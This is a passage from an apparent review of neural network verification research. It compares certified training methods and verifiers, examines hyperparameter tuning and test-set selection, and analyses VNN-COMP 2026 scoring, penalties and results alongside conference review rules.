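| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Timed out | 3 | 18 |

Timeouts make up 30 percent of the benchmark but only 5 percent of the original tasks. α,β-CROWN settled 95 percent of the original tasks but solved 38 of the 60 benchmark instances, or 63 percent, with an average time limit of about six minutes. Most of that drop presumably comes from the choice of instances, because the networks are the same.

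Its 38 answers were 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs, so it "solved" 18.3 percent of the benchmark's 60 instances without certifying any image. Neither proof rate, 27 out of 60 or 0 out of 60, estimates the certified accuracy of the six networks.

In principle, weighting the instances could undo this selection. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, each of the three sampled timeouts represents about 478 tasks. But the competition report gives the size of only the timeout group, not the other three, and two or three instances per group would give a very rough estimate in any case.

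Solved counts are also hard to compare between years. Brix and colleagues note that the competition's benchmarks and tools keep changing, and that developers tune some tools heavily for the current benchmarks. The competition reused one 2020 benchmark in the next two years, but few of its instances remained unsolved, which left little room to measure progress. Certified accuracy is easier to follow over time because CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is the same test every year, though part of any increase may come from better verifiers rather than better networks.

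### What both groups need to see

A paper that compares training methods can also be useful to people who build verifiers, and the reverse, if it reports the following:

- ordinary accuracy, accuracy under a named attack and certified accuracy, all on the same inputs
- separate counts of proofs, counterexamples and unsettled cases
- the time limit, the hardware and the time each verifier needed
- the rule for choosing inputs, including which ones the authors left out

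The first two items let a machine learning researcher see how much of a low certified accuracy might be due to the verifier. The third lets a formal methods researcher judge whether another verifier does better on the same problems. The last shows both whether a percentage describes the whole test set or only its difficult part.

Melis and colleagues report all three kinds of accuracy for their networks, using AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks. Maleki and colleagues go further by reporting the results of two verifiers on the same images, along with ordinary accuracy, accuracy under PGD and average running times, for 16 combinations of training method and radius. These results let machine learning researchers compare the training methods and formal methods researchers compare the verifiers on a fixed network.

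Their results compare α,β-CROWN with their incomplete method under particular limits on time and memory. α,β-CROWN had up to 120 seconds per property and a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, and it often certified slightly fewer images. On one MNIST network, for example, it certified 93.33 percent of 300 images and their method certified 94.67 percent, a difference of four images. Because α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier, it could close such a gap with more time or memory. On CIFAR-10, their method also needed about 305 seconds per image on average, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN.

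The table for Challenging Certified Training covers whole test sets and gives the timeouts, so the ranges above can be calculated from it. Kaulen also published the networks in the competition's standard format. A developer can therefore run a new verifier on all the test images and report both how many timeouts it resolves and how much it raises certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy equals true robust accuracy when a verifier settles every image in a test set. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier did so for one MNIST classifier, where both measures are 95.62 percent.

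## Tuning and selective reporting on both sides

Certified accuracy and the number of solved instances both depend on settings called hyperparameters. These include a training method's learning rate, its schedule for raising the radius and the weights for the parts of its loss, as well as a verifier's rules for computing bounds and splitting cases. A researcher who spends weeks tuning a new method and an afternoon tuning its rivals will probably find that the new method performs better, even if every reported number is correct.

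### Single settings and trade-off curves

A network produced by certified training has two accuracies, standard and certified, and raising one usually lowers the other. The table shows four networks trained with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues trained the last two.

| Origin | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier literature | 71.52% | 53.97% |
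| CTBench (Mao and colleagues) | 67.60% | 57.11% |
| Kaulen and colleagues, network 1 | 76.78% | 59.86% |
| Kaulen and colleagues, network 2 | 76.33% | 60.94% |

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both certified and ordinary accuracy and better on at least one. Network 2 has 1.08 points more certified accuracy than network 1 but 0.45 points less ordinary accuracy, so neither dominates the other. Each of the last two networks dominates both of them. The networks that no other network dominates form a Pareto front, a curve of the best available trade-offs.

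An author who reports a single network also chooses which point on this curve to compare. Kaulen and colleagues found that most papers on certified training do not disclose what their authors tuned for. Mao's team maximized certified accuracy, while De Palma's team maximized the sum of the two accuracies. This choice can change which network ranks higher. Of the first two networks, the CTBench one has the higher certified accuracy, but the older one has the higher sum (125.49 compared with 124.71).

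### Two attempts at a fair comparison

Mao and colleagues built CTBench because researchers often copied their rivals' results from earlier papers, even though those papers used different verifiers and time limits. They also accuse earlier authors of systematically undertuning hyperparameters. They put all the methods into one code library and searched for good settings for each.

In the process they found errors in how existing code handled batch normalization, a standard step that rescales each layer's values using the average and spread of a batch of training images. Only someone who read the code closely would have noticed these errors. Some programs computed the average and spread from only part of a batch. Others changed them between the attack and the ordinary loss, so the two parts of the training loss in effect described different networks.

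Better tuning removed most of the newer methods' apparent progress over plain IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. IBP's certified accuracy rose from 93.10 to 93.80 percent, above the best published figure for any newer method in the comparison, 93.62 percent. When the newer methods were tuned as well, IBP was only 0.15 points behind the best of them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, most of the progress was real, since tuning reduced MTL-IBP's lead over IBP only from 10.4 to 8.4 points.

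Mao helped develop two of the methods in the comparison, and the same group at ETH Zurich developed SABR. But a competing method, MTL-IBP, had the highest certified accuracy in their tests on CIFAR-10 at both radii and on TinyImageNet, which makes bias toward their own methods less likely.

CTBench still compared one setting per method, whereas Kaulen and colleagues searched for whole fronts. They studied IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the following procedure:

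1. Define a wide range for every setting, including values that earlier researchers had considered unnecessary.
2. Train a network and measure its ordinary accuracy and the share of images that fast, incomplete verifiers can certify.
3. Use a statistical model of the results so far to pick the setting most likely to extend the front, and train again. Each run has 100 trials, and three runs with different random seeds give 300 trials per method and benchmark.
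4. Combine the three fronts, remove near-duplicates and check the remaining networks with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The search also has minimum accuracies, to avoid wasting trials on networks that are accurate but almost uncertifiable, or easy to certify but inaccurate. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the minimums are 60 percent ordinary accuracy and 40 percent certified accuracy.

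The second step is the weak point, because a fast verifier may rank networks differently from a complete one. The two rankings of the networks on the front agreed perfectly for IBP and CROWN-IBP at 8/255, but their rank correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. Complete verification adds most at that radius, so the search may have missed some of MTL-IBP's best settings.

### What more thorough tuning changed

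Kaulen and colleagues report that CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy over the best earlier results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. (In the table above, network 1 gains 5.3 points over the older network in ordinary accuracy and 5.9 in certified accuracy.) This gain was possible partly because later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the verified one, a step the search showed to be crucial. Newer methods had therefore been compared with weakened versions of the old ones.

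Newer methods had suffered too. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the original papers gave these results for SABR and MTL-IBP:

| Method | Ordinary, original | Certified, original | Ordinary, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 28.85% | 20.46% | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56% | 26.09% | 39.80% | 30.45% |

In the original results, MTL-IBP has far higher ordinary and certified accuracy than SABR. After retuning, SABR has slightly higher ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly higher certified accuracy, so the choice depends on what the user needs. Almost all of the apparent difference in ordinary accuracy came from the settings.

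At the larger CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. This is fair for certified accuracy, where one retuned IBP network reaches 35.35 percent and a comparable MTL-IBP network reaches 35.27 percent. But the same MTL-IBP network is still 3.2 points ahead in ordinary accuracy, compared with 5.8 points in CTBench, so the conclusion is a little too pessimistic on that measure.

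Some of the gains in certified accuracy may come from the verifier, since earlier papers used MN-BaB or Oval instead of α,β-CROWN. Gains in ordinary accuracy must come from training, because ordinary accuracy does not depend on the verifier. Kaulen's group specializes in automated configuration and has an interest in showing that it matters. Their own control experiment kept the published settings for MTL-IBP and varied only α, the weight on the verified loss, over 20 values. The full search was competitive with this sweep, and sometimes better at 2/255. A researcher who already has good settings can therefore draw a useful curve with far fewer than 300 trials.

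In the full procedure for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search took 237 hours and complete verification took more than five times as long. The shorter limit of 100 seconds cut verification time to about a sixth, though Kaulen and colleagues describe the reduction as more than tenfold. They write in the main text that this limit preserved the fronts, but more cautiously in the appendix that it recovered most of the networks on them. Certified accuracies were somewhat lower, but reducing the number of trials harmed the results more, so they advise researchers with little computing power to shorten the time limit first. They also want the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images.

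### Choosing settings on the test set

A test set is meant to estimate how a network will do on new images, but the estimate is less reliable if researchers also use the test set to choose the network. Suppose ten networks would each be certified on 64 percent of images in the long run. On a test set of 10,000 images, each measured score has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would be about 0.7 points too high on average. In practice, the inflation from ten equally good networks would be smaller because certified networks tend to make the same mistakes, as Mao and colleagues found, but researchers try many more than ten networks, which increases it.

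Kaulen and colleagues describe tuning on the test set as seemingly common in certified training, citing CTBench as one example, and call it "clearly problematic". They tuned on the test set in their own main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier ones, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings. The Pareto fronts from the test-set searches dominated the corresponding new ones in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalize.

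The same applies to their own record results, since a search with 300 trials has more chances to produce a lucky result than tuning by hand. The size of the effect is less certain. Setting aside a fifth of the training images leaves fewer to learn from, and this alone could lower a front unless the final networks are retrained on all the images.

Random variation in training adds to the problem. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their chosen settings with three seeds each, some settings from the front were worse than others on both measures. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, so they disregard differences smaller than that. By this standard, the gap between CTBench's two best methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which certified 64.41 and 64.21 percent, is too small to rank them.

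### Settings for verifiers

A verifier's settings can matter as much as the settings for training. *Propositions accompanying the dissertation Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification* states that verifiers based on mixed-integer programming are sensitive to their settings and that automated configuration can greatly improve these verifiers.

In experiments on an MNIST network trained for robustness, running several automatically chosen solver settings in parallel cut average processor time on solvable problems by a factor of 4.7 for the verifier MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus, a verifier of the same type. Timeouts fell by about 30 and 38 percent, respectively. A single new setting did not significantly improve the average time. It could be 500 times faster than the default on one problem but time out on another that the default solved.

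Adjusting a verifier to reduce timeouts can produce more proofs, which raises a network's certified accuracy without changing the network. Kaulen and colleagues kept α,β-CROWN's default settings, except for the batch size, because tuning might have helped one training method more than another. This avoids deliberate bias, but the defaults may still suit some networks better than others. Settings also affected how many false proofs α,β-CROWN produced on SoundnessBench.

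In the annual verification competition, each team supplies the settings for its own tool. The teams describe different habits in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues:

- The NNV team tailors its approach to each benchmark. Depending on the size of the problem, NNV may start with a rough approximation or an exact analysis.
- Agate's developer changed only the batch size, for benchmarks with large networks.
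- The NeuralSAT team says that its tool needs no tuning and runs on all the benchmarks as it is.

NeuralSAT's results support its developers' statement. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code, which came second of seven tools in 2025 and fourth of thirteen in 2026. NNV came fifth in both years, so tailoring is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high ranking. However, developers can adapt a tool to a competition without using separate settings for each benchmark. If they test every new version on the same problems for years, they will tend to keep the defaults that work well on those problems.

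Participants in the competition had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Much certified training research lacks this safeguard. It works like a separate validation set, but only to the extent that the final problems are new. Of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track, 15 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, so teams had already had plenty of time to study those kinds of problems.

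Results from tuned entries are also a poor guide to what an ordinary user can expect. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and tells people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the competition results. The leading verifiers are complicated to configure, so Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to show what people without expert knowledge can achieve.

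### Who chooses the problems

Many people who propose benchmarks also enter tools. In 2026, the α,β-CROWN team proposed at least six of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, and all benchmarks have equal weight. Stanley Bak, an organizer who belongs to the nnenum and vibecheck teams, proposed or helped propose three more. Proposers also set the time limit for each instance, as long as the whole benchmark stays within six hours. A different limit can change which verifier wins.

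This overlap does not prove unfairness, since people who build verifiers know which problems are hard. The α,β-CROWN team routinely removes instances that plain CROWN can solve, which also denies its own tool easy points. This leaves in problems that CROWN fails on but a very different method might solve. The choice of network type could matter more. For example, when the team proposes vision transformers, it rewards tools that support them, including its own.

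Participants then vote. A benchmark enters the main track, and so counts toward the main ranking, if at least half of them vote to put it there. One with less support goes into a separate extended track if it gets at least one vote. No team can get its own benchmark into the main track alone, but teams have a reason to vote for problems their tools can handle. In 2026, six benchmarks went into the extended track, and four of these were available only in a new version of the specification format that some tools did not fully support. This is consistent with teams voting for benchmarks their tools can already read, but does not prove that they do.

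### Which problems are shared

Researchers in both communities tune their settings on problems they have already seen, and the people who design the tests often compete in them. Both communities also look for a single best method where several methods have different strengths. Kaulen's Pareto fronts show that SABR and MTL-IBP have different strengths, and another of the dissertation's propositions is that verifiers do too.

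The problems with single settings and copied results occur mainly in certified training. A verifier does not have to trade one kind of accuracy against another, and the competition's organizers run every tool themselves and publish the losses along with the wins. In certified training, researchers who propose a new method usually run the comparison themselves or copy their rivals' numbers. Voting on benchmarks happens only in the competition. Certified training researchers conventionally use a few datasets, radii and the CNN-7 network, which limits their choice of problems but not of settings.

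In both communities, tuning inflates expectations of performance on new images or new networks, but it does not make a sound verifier's proofs false. A network chosen on the test set is still robust on the test images that a sound verifier certified, and a verifier tuned for a benchmark still solved those instances.

Tuning on the test set is a more serious fault in certified training than in verification, because people train a classifier to use it on new images. A user with one network to verify can try many settings and keep any proof that results, since failed attempts do not weaken it. Tuning a verifier to a problem is therefore legitimate, but it takes time and expertise that the verification competition does not include in its time limits. Running every tool with both its public default settings and its team's chosen ones would show how much of each score depends on that tuning.

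## The annual verification competition and its scoring

VNN-COMP is the main place where verifiers from both communities are tested on the same problems under the same rules. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the organizers collected benchmarks from April to June, received the verifiers by mid-July and presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. Eleven teams entered thirteen verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025 and one of them withdrew.

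### The 2026 rules

The organizers run every verifier themselves on rented Amazon computers. Each team chooses one of three machines that cost about the same to rent, which lets methods that need many processors compete with methods that need a graphics card. One machine has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer processors but include a card. In 2026, ten verifiers ran on a machine with a graphics card, including the top eight.

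Each instance is scored as follows:

- A correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points.
- An incorrect answer costs 150 points.
- An "unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing.

There is no bonus for speed. The organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when verifiers disagree, any verifier that claims a violation must supply a valid counterexample. If none does, the organizers accept the "proved" result.

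The organizers then add up each verifier's points on a benchmark, divide by the highest total any verifier reached on it, and multiply by 100. A negative total becomes zero. A verifier's overall score is the sum of its scores on all 24 benchmarks in the main track, so the maximum is 2,400.

This gives every benchmark equal weight in the overall score, so each instance counts for more in a benchmark with fewer instances. A correct answer was worth 0.09 points on safeNLP, which had 1,080 instances, and 8.3 points on cersyve, a benchmark on the safety of control systems, which had 12.

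### The 2026 results

| Place | Verifier | Score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
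| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

More than half of α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck came from one benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. No verifier proved anything on that benchmark, so the gap between first and second place came more from finding counterexamples than from proving robustness.

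The equal weighting also explains why Bright placed below NNV despite giving more correct answers. Bright took part in 11 benchmarks and NNV in 19.

### How penalties and time bonuses changed

The first contest, in 2020, had no overall ranking. In 2021 and 2022, a wrong answer carried a 100-point penalty, and the fastest verifiers on each instance earned a small bonus. The organizers raised the penalty to 150 points after 2022, and by 2025 they had dropped the time bonus. The 2026 result tables still include a column for the fastest verifier, but all its entries are zero.

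Ladner and colleagues do not give reasons for these changes, but one possible reason is that verifiers' startup times are only estimates. These range from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 for ACT. The organizers estimate them by running each verifier on trivial networks, and now use the estimates only to adjust the time limits. The best verifiers take only one or two seconds on many ACAS Xu problems, so a small error in an estimate could have decided which verifier got a bonus.

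Without the bonus, an answer after 100 seconds earns as many points as an answer after one. This suits an engineer with a single network to approve. It is less helpful to a machine learning researcher who wants to certify 10,000 test images and would have to look up the running times in the report's appendix.

The higher penalty makes it riskier to answer "proved" without a proof. Whether the risk is enough to deter this depends on how likely other verifiers are to expose a false answer.

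### When an unproved "proved" pays

Suppose a verifier has failed to settle an instance. It can answer "unknown" and get nothing, or it can answer "proved" anyway. Let q be the probability that another verifier then produces a valid counterexample. The expected number of points from guessing is

10 · (1 − q) − 150 · q = 10 − 160q

This is positive when q is below 1/16, or 6.25 percent. Under the old penalty of 100 points, the limit was 1/11, or about 9 percent.

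A false "proved" is penalized only if someone finds a counterexample, so a verifier is less likely to be penalized than to be wrong. If the other verifiers find only half of the counterexamples that exist, guessing "proved" raises its expected score as long as the property has less than a 1 in 8 chance of being false.

Counting negative totals as zero weakens the penalty further, because a verifier with no points on a benchmark cannot lose any by guessing there.

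In the published results, no verifier found a valid counterexample on four benchmarks, and only one was found on a fifth. A program that answered "proved" every time, without opening the network file, would have scored 100 on each of the first four and 73 on the fifth. Its heavy losses on other benchmarks would mostly have counted as zero. Its total would have been at least 473, ahead of SobolBox and Agate.

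A slightly better program would first run an attack and answer "proved" only if the attack found nothing. Its score can be estimated from the public results of SuperSimple, which uses a standard attack. On safeNLP, that attack found all 662 counterexamples, so the program would have answered every instance correctly. On CIFAR-100, the attack found 33 counterexamples, and no other verifier found more. The program would have answered "proved" on the other 167 instances and scored 2,000 points, compared with 1,600 for α,β-CROWN, which answered "proved" only when it found a proof. Over the whole main track, the program would have scored about 1,400 and come fifth.

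Nothing suggests that any team entered such a program on purpose. Teams describe their methods in the competition report, most publish their code, and a researcher caught guessing would lose credibility as well as points. Money may also be at stake, since the VNN-COMP website invites sponsors to support cash prizes. The more realistic danger is an accidental bug that makes a verifier answer "proved" too readily, which may raise its score without giving its developers any warning.

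### SobolBox

SobolBox shows what the rules do with answers that openly lack a proof. Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar developed it as a tool for finding counterexamples, and it treats the network as a black box. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the network on inputs spread evenly over the allowed region by a Sobol sequence, which leaves fewer gaps than random sampling.
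2. If none of these inputs is a counterexample, it picks the regions with the most extreme outputs and uses two optimization methods to push the outputs further.
3. It searches for counterexamples around the extremes it has found.
4. If the range of outputs found in this way satisfies the property, it answers "proved".

The range in the last step always lies inside the true range, because it contains only outputs that SobolBox has found. This is why Das calls SobolBox's "proved" answers unsound.

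The organizers counted 204 of these answers as correct. They also counted two of SobolBox's results as incorrect, both on cGAN, a benchmark of image generators. Even if both were false proofs, they would make up about 1 in 100 of its "proved" answers, far below the limit of 1 in 16.

The credited answers were also nearly all true, since other verifiers proved the properties in at least 203 of the 204 cases. When a good search finds no counterexample, the property often does hold, at least on these benchmarks, so guessing that it holds tends to gain points.

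If SobolBox had reported only its counterexamples, it would have scored between about 227 and 277 points instead of 450.8, depending on what the two incorrect results were. Its unproved answers therefore added at least 170 points. The penalty for the two incorrect results reduced its cGAN score from 95 to zero.

### What the count of incorrect answers means

The number of incorrect answers is a poor measure of soundness, partly because it combines two kinds of failure. A verifier can answer "proved" when a counterexample exists, or it can answer "violated" without giving a valid counterexample. In the second case, the answer may still be correct.

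Agate accounts for 955 of the 1,135 answers scored as incorrect. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit this explanation, since Agate got no credit for any counterexample and received 661 penalties on safeNLP, a benchmark with 662 violated properties. Most of Agate's answers that were scored as incorrect were probably true.

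α,β-CROWN's only penalty also seems to be of this kind. It concerns an instance of SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, for which no verifier produced a valid counterexample. Under the rules, a "proved" there would have counted as correct, so α,β-CROWN must have answered "violated" without valid evidence. The penalty gave it 83 points on that benchmark and Vibecheck 100, although α,β-CROWN had solved 59 instances and Vibecheck 53. If α,β-CROWN had simply answered "proved", it would have gained 10 points instead of losing 150, whether or not the property was true.

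NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench, which reduced its score on both to zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and taken third place from PyRAT. The totals do not show how many of the 94 were false proofs.

The organizers can check every counterexample, but they catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample to the same property. Their count of false proofs is therefore a lower limit, and the true number may be much higher on benchmarks where counterexamples are hard to find.

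ACT's 200 "proved" answers on the ViT benchmark are the hardest to interpret. They typically took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties, some of which took more than a minute. Yet on CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. It would be surprising if ACT were so much better on vision transformers, which are harder for most verifiers. Marabou's unsound results in 2023 were also on vision transformers.

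None of this shows that ACT's answers are false. No verifier found a counterexample to any of them, so the organizers credited all 200. This lowered every other verifier's score on the benchmark, because those scores were measured against ACT's 2,000 points. α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 instead of 100, and Vibecheck scored 55.5 instead of about 90. The order of the thirteen verifiers would have been the same without ACT's answers on this benchmark.

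A higher penalty would not solve this problem, because a false "proved" goes unpenalized if nobody can find a counterexample. It would mostly hurt teams with bugs like Agate's. Ladner and colleagues suggest two better remedies. For benchmarks whose answers are known in advance, the organizers may start marking results against those answers. In the longer term, they want to require verifiers to supply a checkable proof with every "proved".

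### Counterexamples that depend on rounding

Even a counterexample can be hard to judge, because an input may violate a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. Wu (2025) describes such inputs in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to the competition's mailing list. The organizers therefore computed the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance for such differences and once with a small one.

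In earlier contests, the tolerance for rounding also applied to the limits on the input. This in effect enlarged the region that the verifier had to check, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct.

In 2026, the organizers ran every reported input in a fixed software environment and ignored any outputs that the verifier had supplied. They then sorted the counterexamples as follows:

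| Reported input | Output in the organizers' run | Points | Can it overturn a "proved"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Within the limits | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | No |
| Within the limits | Misses by more | −150 | No |
| Outside the limits | Any | −150 | No |

In the earlier example where class A scores 1.00005 and the network is barely robust, a verifier that reports x = 1.0001 now gets a penalty. One that reports x = 1 still gets 10 points because the output misses a violation by only 0.00005. A verifier that answers "proved" also gets 10 points.

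Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points. (Ladner and colleagues also write that only exact counterexamples received the regular score, which does not fit their statement that near misses received full points.)

They call the new rule a compromise because using the same software each time makes the results repeatable but does not settle what happens to a borderline input in exact arithmetic.

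### From solvers to graphics processors

α,β-CROWN has won every contest since 2021, the first year with an overall ranking. Bound propagation on graphics processors was therefore ahead of solver-based verification from the first ranked contest. At least five of the seven papers that α,β-CROWN's developers list as its foundations appeared at NeurIPS or ICLR. Ladner and colleagues write that in 2026, as in 2025, the best verifiers combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

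The advantage appears on large image classifiers, while methods that solve many linear programs remain competitive on networks with few inputs or simple structure. nnenum, which runs on ordinary processors and solves linear programs, proved all 139 true ACAS Xu properties, as many as α,β-CROWN. It also solved every instance of two other benchmarks, on aircraft maintenance and on steering an aircraft along a taxiway. But it did not enter the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 properties.

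ACAS Xu also gives a rough idea of the progress since Reluplex. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware rather than better algorithms.

Formal methods researchers have since taken up the same techniques. PyRAT, from the abstract interpretation tradition, now splits ReLUs and computes bounds on graphics processors. NeuralSAT organizes its search like a solver for logical formulas but also runs on a graphics processor. CORA, which came out of the analysis of physical systems such as vehicles, uses a graphics processor to handle many cases at once. Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, builds on DeepPoly and CROWN.

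The scoring gives developers little reason to keep some of the stricter guarantees of formal methods. A proof earns the same 10 points whether or not it accounts for rounding. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but it competed on a machine with a graphics card.

Machine learning developers have also adapted to the contest. Every entrant must read properties in a common format, and many of these, such as voltage limits in a power grid or the stability of a flying robot, are unrelated to small changes to an image. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600 points in the extended track, where some properties concern several networks at once. Its team also proposed the SoundnessBench benchmark, where the tool received its only penalty.

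Vibecheck suggests that these techniques have become easy to combine. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that the AI wrote the program from their instructions. It combines bound propagation, tuned slopes like those in α,β-CROWN, mixed-integer programming, two representations of output sets taken from the formal methods literature, and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they think may be new. It beat every entry except α,β-CROWN, including nnenum, which is also from Stony Brook.

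Vibecheck received no penalties, which for its "proved" answers means only that nobody exposed a false one. The benchmarks designed to test verifiers provide somewhat better evidence. Vibecheck solved all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, whose answers are known in advance, and answered 53 of the 60 SoundnessBench instances without an error. But it has no record from earlier contests, and a developer can now produce a competitive verifier much faster than others can check its code.

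## What conferences reward and what they check

Reviewers read the paper before a conference publishes a new verifier or training method, but whether anyone also runs the code depends on the conference. CAV and TACAS, two of the main formal methods conferences, have separate committees that install authors' software and try to reproduce the published results. The machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR mostly rely on authors to describe their experiments fully and release their code. These differences are the basis for one explanation of the divide between the two communities, that each produces what its own conferences reward.

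### Rules and paper categories

The table compares the 2026 rules in CAV's *Call for Papers, 38th International Conference on Computer Aided Verification*, ETAPS's *TACAS 2026*, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* and the corresponding call from ICML. (ETAPS is the group of conferences that TACAS belongs to.)

| | CAV | TACAS | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of paper | Regular, short tool, short application, industrial | Research, case study, regular tool, tool demonstration | Main track with five contribution types | Main track without tool papers |
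| Page limit | 18 for regular papers, 10 for others | 6 for tool demonstrations, 16 for others | 9 | 8 |
| Deadline | 28 January 2026 | 16 October 2025 for tool papers | 6 May 2026 | 28 January 2026 |
| Reviewers judge | Correctness, technical depth, significance, novelty, clarity, elegance | Novelty, significance, correctness, clarity | Quality, clarity, significance, originality | Soundness, presentation, significance, originality |

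The page limits exclude references and appendices. They are hard to compare because CAV and TACAS use Springer's small single-column page, while an ICML page has two columns and holds much more text. ICLR works much like the other two machine learning conferences, with a deadline in late September.

The criteria are similar, but ICML uses "soundness" differently, asking reviewers whether correct proofs or well-designed experiments support a paper's claims. A paper on SABR, whose training bound is unsound in the verification sense, could therefore get full marks for soundness as long as it describes the bound accurately.

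CAV and TACAS do not require reviewers to read appendices, and the main track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) does not require them to read supplementary material. Authors often put long proofs there, so a conference can accept a verification algorithm even though no reviewer has read the proof that it is sound.

The clearest difference between the communities is the tool paper. A short tool paper at CAV describes a program or a new version of one, and need not contain new research. Its authors cite refereed work to show that the tool is correct and useful, and compare it with other tools where appropriate. TACAS expects more of a regular tool paper, including novel techniques and benchmarks against rival tools and earlier versions. It also accepts short demonstrations, which it has made easier to write. Under the rules in ETAPS's *TACAS 2027*, these can present an existing tool with no new features,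 no novel case study and no thorough evaluation, but the software must still pass artifact evaluation.

NeurIPS has no category for tool papers. Its five contribution types are general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results (NeurIPS, 2026). Separate tracks take position papers and papers on evaluations and datasets. A benchmark like SoundnessBench would suit the evaluations track, and a new way to compute bounds would suit the general type. If the α,β-CROWN team spent a year making its verifier easier to install and extending it to more types of layer, that work would not fit any of the five types well, but it could become a short tool paper at CAV.

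CAV and ICML had the same deadline in 2026, and CAV does not allow simultaneous submission to other conferences. A group with one new result therefore had to choose between formal methods and machine learning reviewers. If CAV rejected the paper on 17 April, the group had 19 days to rewrite it for machine learning reviewers before the NeurIPS deadline on 6 May.

### Acceptance figures

The figures below come from the 2025 and 2026 proceedings of CAV (*Computer Aided Verification*), from the proceedings of TACAS (*Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems*), including those edited by Gurfinkel and Heule (2025), and from FMCAD, a smaller conference on formal methods in computer-aided design.

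| Conference | Submitted | Accepted | Rate | Tool papers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV 2025 | 305 | 79 | 26% | 24 |
| CAV 2026 | 319 | 81 | 25% | 21 |
| TACAS 2025 | 148 | 46 | 31% | – |
| TACAS 2026 | 177 | 56 | 32% | – |
| FMCAD 2026 | 224 | 70 | 31% | 24, including case studies |

(The TACAS figures leave out 14 papers in 2025 and 16 in 2026 from a software verification competition. If the 177 submissions include those 16, the 2026 rate is 35 percent.)

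The large machine learning conferences are about as selective as CAV. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted about 5,300 of 21,600 main-track papers, or just under 25 percent, and ICML accepted about 3,300 of 12,100, or 27 percent. But NeurIPS accepted about 67 times as many papers as CAV, and a committee that ran the software behind every accepted paper would need thousands of members.

These are totals for whole conferences, and neural networks are a small part of the formal methods ones. Of the 56 papers that ETAPS lists for TACAS 2026, only one has a title about verifying the robustness of neural networks, and it concerns graph neural networks. TACAS's topic list includes machine learning as a verification technique, but not as something to verify. CAV's list includes formal methods for machine learning models.

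### How artifact evaluation works

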